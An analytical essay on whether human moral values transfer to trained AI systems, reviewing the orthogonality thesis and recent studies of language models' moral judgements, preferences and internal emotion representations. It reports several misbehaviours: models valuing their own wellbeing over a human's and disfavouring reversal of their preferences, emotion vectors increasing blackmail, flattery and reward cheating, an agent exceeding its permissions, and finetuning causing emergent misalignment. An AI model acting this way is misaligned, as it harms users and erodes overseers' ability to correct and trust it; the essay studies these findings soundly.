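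Sekatskaya asks why a superintelligent AI that had acquired a friendly moral sense would not delete it once the AI was able to and no longer needed people. She compares this to offering people a "Psychopathy Pill" that would stop them from caring about babies. Most would refuse it, even for a large reward, because they care about babies now. She thinks an AI that really identified with its friendly values would refuse to delete them for the same reason, provided humans respected it as an agent with rights.

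This may explain how a mind could keep its concern for others, but not how it would acquire that concern. The paperclip maximiser would likewise refuse a kindness pill, because a kind maximiser would make fewer paperclips. If an AI had learned to treat people well only because it needed them, it would have no such reason to refuse the Psychopathy Pill.

Sekatskaya also proposes a social contract in which AIs would have a legal right to continue existing and to own the computers they run on. She expects several powerful AIs to police one another, because a takeover by any one would endanger the rest. In the game, this would make betrayal less rewarding. If the others punished the stronger player so that it got 1 point per round after a breakdown instead of 2.8, its threshold would fall from 0.91 back to 0.5. But the others would need to gain something from punishing it. They might want to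 protect a useful trading partner or stop a dangerous rival, but neither motive gives them a reason to protect someone who is useless to all of them.

The patients in the hospital are in that position. They have nothing to trade and can't retaliate, so the maximiser gets more from their beds than it could from their goodwill. The staff might defend the patients, but only because they already care about them or have some other reason to.

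In the *Enquiry* of 1751, Hume imagined a similar case, in which rational creatures lived among humans but were too weak ever to make us feel the effects of their resentment. He thought that we would not, strictly speaking, owe them justice, because rules of justice exist for the benefit of those who live by them. Only our humanity would oblige us to treat them gently. Humans may have evolved pity because it helped them raise children and keep friends, but they feel it without first checking whether the sufferer can help them in return, and they sometimes feel it for strangers and animals. A mind that cooperated only when it expected to benefit would treat Hume's creatures well only while they were useful to it.

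## How far human values carry over to trained AI systems

Developers of AI systems can train a system on what people have written about consideration, then reward it for considerate answers, rather than wait for evolution or trade to make it considerate. This is roughly how companies build *large language models*, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A mind drawn at random from the space of possible minds would almost never be able to write a letter of condolence. Language models are not random draws, because developers adjust them until their letters resemble the ones people write.

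### Two stages of training

In the first stage, called pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next word, or part of a word, in a huge collection of mostly human writing. After each prediction, an algorithm slightly changes the model's billions of internal numbers to make the right word more likely. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) points out that information about feelings helps with this task. A frustrated customer writes differently from a satisfied one, so a model that detects frustration will predict the customer's words better.

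In the second stage, developers turn the text predictor into an assistant. Sofroniew and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic compare the assistant to a character in a novel, with the model as the author. Developers train this character to be helpful, honest and harmless. They can't specify what it should do in every situation, so the model fills the gaps with what it learned about people in pretraining.

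One common method for the second stage is to have people compare two answers and train the model to give more answers like the ones they prefer. Another is to write down principles, sometimes called a constitution, and train the model to follow them. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that both methods capture human values badly. Someone who puts her career before her friends might do so out of ambition or because her family expects it, and a record of her choices looks the same either way. Preferences also leave out the reasons behind a value, such as valuing honesty because it makes trust possible. Written principles can include reasons, but the model still has to interpret them. The paper's example is an AI moderator that bans members of a minority for using a slur they have reclaimed.

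### Whether models learn values together with knowledge

Francis Heylighen, who studies complex systems at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, thinks that pretraining alone goes a long way towards making models ethical. His argument in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, a paper from August 2026, runs roughly as follows:

1. Language models learn to predict what people write.
2. People mostly write things that their readers will find morally acceptable.
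3. So the likely continuations of a text are mostly acceptable as well as factually correct.
4. A model produces likely continuations, so it can't use its knowledge without also applying human values.

Heylighen concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models. If you give one the words "Killing innocent people is", it will probably continue with "morally wrong" and almost certainly not with "a type of motor sport". If you ask it to design a system that makes as many paperclips as possible, it will suggest machinery and cheap materials. He thinks it will never suggest human flesh, even if it knows a chemical process that would work, because nothing people write makes that a plausible next step in a business plan.

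A cleverer system might seem able to drop the human values and search directly for the plan that yields the most paperclips. Heylighen answers that no computer could carry out this search. An answer of 500 words, each from a vocabulary of 10,000, could take

10,000⁵⁰⁰ = 10²⁰⁰⁰

different forms, far more than there are particles in the universe. Any real mind has to ignore nearly all of its options and consider only the relevant ones, and he argues that values are what tell it which ones are relevant.

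This last step is the weakest. A mind needs some way of picking out what matters for its goal, but this needn't include concern for the people in its way. A burglar, for example, learns from experience to look for open windows and absent owners. These shortcuts save him from considering every possible sequence of events, but they don't make him kinder.

Whether likely text is mostly acceptable also depends on what comes before it. Novels contain murderers, and some websites contain people who praise them. If a story has just introduced a torturer who enjoys his work, a good prediction of his next sentence will be cruel. To predict human writing well, a model has to learn how different kinds of people talk, including bad ones. Pretraining therefore gives it information about many sets of human values rather than a single set that guides everything it writes. The context or the second stage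 of training determines which of them shows in the output.

Heylighen describes a case that fits badly with his argument. He says a model trying to help a user who is about to lose his job might look for incriminating material on the user's boss to blackmail her. He expects developers to prevent this with guardrails, meaning extra training to refuse such actions. But if unethical steps were as implausible to the model as he says, it would hardly need guardrails against blackmail.

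Heylighen's argument about language models, if correct, supports Quintin Pope's view that the systems people actually build will occupy a small part of the space of possible minds. It does not refute the orthogonality thesis as Bostrom and Armstrong defend it, because they claim only that intelligent minds with strange goals are possible. The argument would also stop applying if developers relied less on imitation and more on rewarding results, because a model rewarded whenever a task succeeds will learn to take whatever steps tend to succeed, whether or not a human author would have written them down.

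### A learner that has read nothing

AI systems that learn only from rewards, without human text, show what the text contributes. *MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) presents 98 small simulated worlds based on trolley problems. The agent moves around a grid and can pull levers and push people. By default, it loses 1 point for every step, gains 100 for reaching its goal and loses 100 if something harms it. This reward does not change if a trolley kills five people, so an agent that learned from it alone would have no more reason to save them than the paperclip maximiser has.

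To make the agent's conduct depend on the people, a designer has to add moral rules and rank them. In one of these worlds, five people die if the agent does nothing, three die if it diverts the trolley, and one dies if it pushes him in front. Suppose that the designer includes a rule against personally harming anyone and a rule against deaths, and gives the higher rule a weight of 200 and the lower one a weight of 1. A policy scores 1 on the first rule if it pushes nobody and 0 if it pushes someone. On the second it scores 1 minus the fraction of the five possible deaths that occur. If the rule against pushing comes first, diverting the trolley scores

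(200 × 1 + 1 × 0.4) ÷ 201 ≈ 0.997,

while the push scores only (200 × 0 + 1 × 0.8) ÷ 201 ≈ 0.004. If the designer reverses the order, the push wins with about 0.80, against 0.40 for diverting the trolley.

Rosen and colleagues found that standard methods for training agents under safety constraints had serious limitations in these worlds. Even an agent that performed perfectly would only be following a ranking that a person had specified. A language model can produce the sentence "you shouldn't push people under trolleys" without being given such a ranking, and Heylighen is right that this is a large difference between the two kinds of system.

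### Predicting, answering and acting

Human values could carry over to a model in three ways. The model might predict which acts people will condemn. It might condemn the same acts when asked for its own view. Or it might act on those judgments while doing a task in a situation its training didn't cover.

An AI system that accurately predicts people's moral judgments may not give the same judgments in its own answers, or act on them if it does. Similarly, a theatre critic can predict that the public will love a play she detests, and a man can say that people ought to hand in lost wallets but keep the next one he finds. Researchers have mostly studied predictions and answers, because it is much easier to give a model a questionnaire than to observe how it acts when, for example, it has access to someone's bank account.

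### Predicting what people will say

A model's predictions of what people would say can differ greatly from its own answers. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, to answer as each of more than 30 politicians and party averages would on 150 proposals for American policy. The simulated politicians spread out from left to right, but when the researchers asked various language models for their own preferences, the models clustered closely together. So one model can express the values of people who disagree widely, and we can't tell from its predictions alone which of those values, if any, will guide its own conduct.

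When models predict moral judgements, they can also make mistakes that people don't. *Value Entanglement* (2026) tested whether models distinguish moral goodness from other kinds of goodness, such as correct grammar. For example, "She feeded the hungry child" describes a kind act in bad English. When people rated sentences for both morality and grammar, the two ratings were almost uncorrelated (0.05). In several open models, which anyone can download, the ratings rose and fell together, as if a kind act improved the grammar. This happened in models with anywhere from 4 billion to 72 billion parameters, so size alone doesn't prevent it, but it did not appear in the closed models tested.

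Heylighen says that models learn to select what is correct and what is good at the same time. The confusion in the open models is what we might expect if they sometimes learned "good" as a single concept. The closed models show that learning from text doesn't have to cause this confusion.

### Giving moral answers

For a model's own answers, the most careful comparison with people comes from Vanessa Cheung and colleagues, in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (2024), which the journal *PNAS* published in 2025 under a slightly different title. They asked a range of language models to decide as a person would, or to advise one, and ran four studies:

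| Study | People | What the researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 285, representative of the United States | 22 realistic dilemmas | Models more altruistic, but also more inclined to endorse doing nothing |
| 2 | 474 | Dilemmas with the question worded in different ways | Same preference for inaction, and most models also leaned towards answering "no" |
| 3 | 491 | Everyday dilemmas adapted from the website Reddit | Both biases again |
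| 4 | None reported | Models with and without fine-tuning as chatbots | Biases probably come from the fine-tuning |

People also prefer inaction, a tendency psychologists call omission bias, but the models showed it more strongly. The people in these studies did not share the models' leaning towards "no". A model with this leaning might answer "no" when asked whether you should report a colleague for fraud, and "no" again when asked whether you should keep quiet about it. A person who gave both answers would seem to have no view about the colleague.

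The fourth study bears directly on Heylighen's argument. The exaggerated bias seems to appear when developers fine-tune the model into a chatbot, perhaps because raters prefer cautious answers. If the models had absorbed their values only from human writing, the bias should have been there before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning changed the moral advice of models that had already learned most of what they knew, so developers can alter a model's values after it has acquired its knowledge.

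Even smaller changes can alter a model's moral judgement. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) re-examined earlier experiments that had reported how well models agree with people. They found that models often gave different judgements when they relabelled the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", and they concluded that the earlier findings don't stand. People's moral judgements are also sensitive to wording, but a judgement that changes with an option's label does not show moral conviction.

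Models also might not give these answers without being pressed. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, a study from January 2026, gave ChatGPT and Anthropic's Sonnet the same dilemmas that people had answered, with the same wording and rating scales. Sometimes a model replied that, as an AI, it had no personal feelings or moral preferences. It was then told to choose an option anyway, and that choice was recorded. An answer given only on the second request isn't strong evidence that a model has moral preferences, though the disclaimer isn't good evidence that it lacks them, because developers may have trained the model to say it.

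### Whose values the answers resemble

People in different societies rank duties differently, so a model that agreed with "human values" would still agree with some people more than others. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, compared five models from American companies with five from Chinese ones. They took 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit and wrote responses that each expressed one of ten values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as security, tradition or benevolence. Each model chose among the responses, and so did 55 people.

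The correlation between any two models' choices was close to 1. Between people, it ranged from −0.79, where one person favoured roughly what the other rejected, to 0.98. If models had absorbed the values of the country where they were built, we would expect at least some difference between Chinese and American models, but they hardly differed on this test.

These results don't show that the models have found the values that both countries share. The requests came from a mostly English-language website and may leave out the issues on which the countries differ most. Mazeika and colleagues found, as earlier research had, that models' preferences about American policy lean left as a group, so models can agree with one another without being near the middle of public opinion. An older test, *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (2024), asked models whom a driverless car should spare in a crash.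 Their answers sometimes differed sharply from people's, and a single model's answers varied with the language of the question. The near-perfect agreement in Huang and colleagues' study may therefore not extend to other subjects or languages.

The models' values, whatever they are, vary much less than those of 55 people. If millions of people take advice from such models, their disagreements could start to fade, because the advice would come from nearly a single point of view.

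### Consistent preferences

A model could give human-sounding answers to individual questions without having anything like a system of values. Mazeika and colleagues tested for such a system by showing 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the right to own property. The models had to say which outcome they preferred, answering only "A" or "B". They were asked each question several times, with the outcomes in both orders, to reduce the effect of the labels.

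They then tried to explain all of a model's choices by giving each outcome a score, called its *utility*. In their method each utility is a bell curve with a mean μ and a variance σ². The probability that the model chooses the first of two outcomes over the second is

Φ((μ₁ − μ₂) ÷ √(σ₁² + σ₂²)),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a certain point. If the means differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose the first outcome 84% of the time. If no set of scores predicts the choices well, the model has no consistent preferences.

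Utility scores predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Larger models' choices also rarely formed cycles, such as preferring a parrot to a bicycle, a bicycle to a holiday and a holiday to a parrot, which no ranking can fit. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, because two of the eight possible combinations of answers are cycles. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sets produced one. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with their highest utility more than 60% of the time.

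This is good evidence that the choices follow a pattern, but weaker evidence that the models care about the outcomes, since a model that consistently described an imaginary person's preferences would pass the same tests. Averaging over both orders also hides some inconsistency, because a model that always picked the outcome listed first would look indifferent between the two.

The pattern includes values that few people would defend. From the choices of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, Mazeika and colleagues calculated that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also ranked its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. If asked directly, the model might deny that it valued one nation's people over another's. A logarithmic curve fitted its choices best, so going from 100 lives to 1,000 counted only as much as going from 10 to 100. People often respond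 to large numbers in a similar way, but most would be embarrassed to hold this as a considered view.

More reassuringly, the more capable a model was, the more strongly it opposed outcomes that gave an AI coercive power. But more capable models also gave lower scores to futures in which their strongest preferences had been reversed. Bostrom predicted that a mind with any goal would tend to protect it, though Mazeika and colleagues say that these answers don't show models resisting such changes.

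As models became more capable, their utilities became more alike, even across companies. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that this happened because the larger models learned from much the same text. Someone who believes that intelligence leads minds to the moral truth might instead see the convergence as support for that view. Capability and shared data increase together in these models, so we can't determine from the convergence which of the two is responsible. The models also converge on some values that a defender of moral truth would presumably not want to count as discoveries.

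### Emotion concepts inside a model

Sentimentalists hold that a moral judgement rests on feeling, so giving the right answer is not enough to count as making one. Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic looked for something that plays the part of feeling in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They listed 171 emotion words and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each, in which a character felt that emotion. They then recorded the model's internal activity as it processed the stories and subtracted the average across all the emotions. This gave a pattern for each emotion, called an emotion vector.

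The vectors responded to the meaning of a situation, not only to emotional words. When a user mentioned taking a painkiller for a bad back, the vectors' activity depended on whether the dose was safe or dangerous, though the rest of the sentence stayed the same. The "loving" vector became active for all 12 test messages about events such as a dog's death or a child's first steps.

To test whether the vectors affect what the model chooses, the researchers wrote 64 activities and had it choose between them in pairs. They turned the choices into Elo ratings, the rating system used in chess. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, formatting tables 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to have high ratings (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated "hostile" tended to have low ones (−0.74).

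They then added a vector to the model's activations while it was reading about one half of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised the ratings of those activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity with a 50% chance of beating a rival would have a chance of about 77% after the first change and about 15% after the second. The vectors also influenced how often the model blackmailed someone, flattered users or cheated to earn a reward. Sofroniew and colleagues call these effects "functional emotions" and say that these don't imply that the model feels anything.

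Some critics think even this name claims too much. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) compares the vectors with what emotions do in animals. Fear changes what an animal pays attention to, how fast it decides and what it wants, all at once. In Claude the vectors change the output, but the evidence doesn't show this wider reorganisation. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) points out that human writing already contains the relations between fear, anger and shame, so a model could learn them without having emotions of its own. The experiment with added vectors doesn't rule this out, because a concept that helps to predict text will also affect the text the model writes. A state that followed what had happened to the system itself would be better evidence. Sofroniew and colleagues found no lasting activity that represented the assistant's own mood, though the model can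 look back at earlier parts of a conversation.

The paperclip maximiser might also have representations of human emotions similar to Claude's emotion vectors. To predict when the hospital staff would panic, it would need a detailed representation of fear, which it could use to keep them calm while it took the beds. Claude's vectors differ in an important way, because they affect the model's own choices as well as its predictions about others. They can make those choices better or worse, since the model learned vectors for desperation and hostility from people just as it learned one for love.

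### From answers to actions

Several studies find that a model's stated values poorly predict the behaviour it then describes or produces. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) asked six models which values they held in scenarios covering 12 cultures and 11 topics, such as health and religion, then had them choose between actions that expressed those values and actions that went against them. The models' choices often didn't match their stated values, and the size of the gap depended on the value, the culture and the topic. Huang and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.3 between their ten models' answers to a standard values questionnaire and the advice the models chose.

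The people in Huang and colleagues' study did little better, with a correlation of 0.4. The models may have copied this failing from humans, or the questionnaire may be a bad measure for both groups.

*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) tested whether models act more consistently with their values when they reason about them first. In 4,941 scenarios, models stated their values, reasoned about the situation and then wrote what they would say in it. The dialogue often departed from the stated values, even when the reasoning had appealed to them. Having a second system check and rewrite the finished dialogue worked better than correcting the reasoning beforehand. If Kant or Smith were right, a fully rational agent would act on its moral conclusions. These models may be far from fully rational, but producing a sound moral argument didn't ensure that they followed it in the dialogue.

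All of these "actions" are still pieces of text about imaginary situations. Companies now also use models as agents that run commands, open accounts and send messages for hours at a time, within set limits. Suppose a company withholds one of the most capable agents ever built because it doesn't reliably keep to those limits in tests before release. This wouldn't show that the model had bad values, because an agent might exceed its limits through eagerness to finish a task or by misreading them. But the model would still have failed to stay within its permissions, even with all the human writing about trust and permission to learn from.

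New situations make it harder to carry human values over to robots. In *Acceptable Misalignment*, van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026) argue that robots can never fully share human values if they keep learning after they leave the factory and set themselves goals that nobody foresaw. They give four reasons: somebody has to choose the values, a short list will be vague and a long one will contain conflicts, values change over time, and engineers may be unable to teach all the exceptions. They recommend designing robots so that their failures do little damage, as playground builders put soft ground under a climbing frame because children will fall. The four reasons don't quite prove that complete agreement is impossible, and the first three also apply to raising children. But they explain why a robot could do well on every familiar dilemma and badly on an unprecedented one.

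### How easily training can change the values

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported an experiment in which they further trained chat models on a narrow task, writing code with security flaws without telling the user. Afterwards the models sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, including that AIs should enslave humans. This did not happen when the users in the training examples had asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The code was equally flawed in both cases, so the difference seems to have come from what it implied about the character who wrote it.

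In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) investigated why such a narrow lesson spreads. They varied the training schedule, looking for a model that learned the narrow task equally well but behaved better elsewhere, and found no convincing example. They also measured how the lesson changed the models' internal activity, and found that the changes on the training examples overlapped considerably with those on unrelated questions, as if both depended on something the lesson had shifted. The damage was uneven, and the models' activity before the lesson partly predicted which answers would go wrong.

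This could give Heylighen some support, since the models' values seem connected to the rest of what they have learned. Otherwise, retraining them on code would have affected only their code. But the connection works for bad values too, because a model that has read about both honest and malicious programmers can become more like either. The retrained models could still answer questions fluently, and presumably still had the information that most people condemn slavery. The retraining changed which answers they gave, which is roughly what we would expect from the orthogonality thesis.

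### What the models' agreement is worth

If a future model gave the same moral answers as thoughtful people everywhere, and acted on them, some people would take this as a sign that human morality holds for minds in general. They would reason that a very different mind had come to the same conclusions.

It would be poor evidence of that, for the same reason that witnesses who copied their statements from one newspaper don't confirm the story. Imagine ten independent witnesses, each of whom is nine times as likely to describe a car as red if it was red than if it wasn't. Together they multiply the odds that it was red by

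9¹⁰ ≈ 3.5 billion.

If nine of ten witnesses copied from the tenth, their statements together multiply the odds only by nine. The answers from Huang and colleagues' ten models agree almost perfectly, but the models learned from overlapping text and went through similar fine-tuning, so we should count them as closer to one witness than ten. Their answers also mostly repeat what people have already said. If human moral judgements are wrong about something, a model that imitates them will probably be wrong in the same way.

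Models could still add some evidence of their own. If a model found a previously unnoticed contradiction in a moral view, people could check the argument themselves, and its soundness wouldn't depend on where the model had learned to reason.

When retraining changes a model's values, it shows that those values depend on training, but not that there is no moral truth independent of training. Armies and cults have trained people to be cruel, and moral realists don't conclude that cruelty is right for those people. A realist can likewise say that Betley's retrained models give false answers about slavery. But she can't say that capable minds always keep moral truths once they have learned them, because these models gave acceptable answers until they were trained further on computer code.

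A fairer test of whether intelligence leads to morality would be to train a very capable system without any human moral writing and see whether it came to object to suffering. This would be hard, because human concerns turn up in nearly everything people write, including medical textbooks and software documentation. Rosen and colleagues' agents learn without such text, but they are far too simple to show what a superintelligent mind would discover, and they avoid killing people only to the extent that somebody penalizes them for it.
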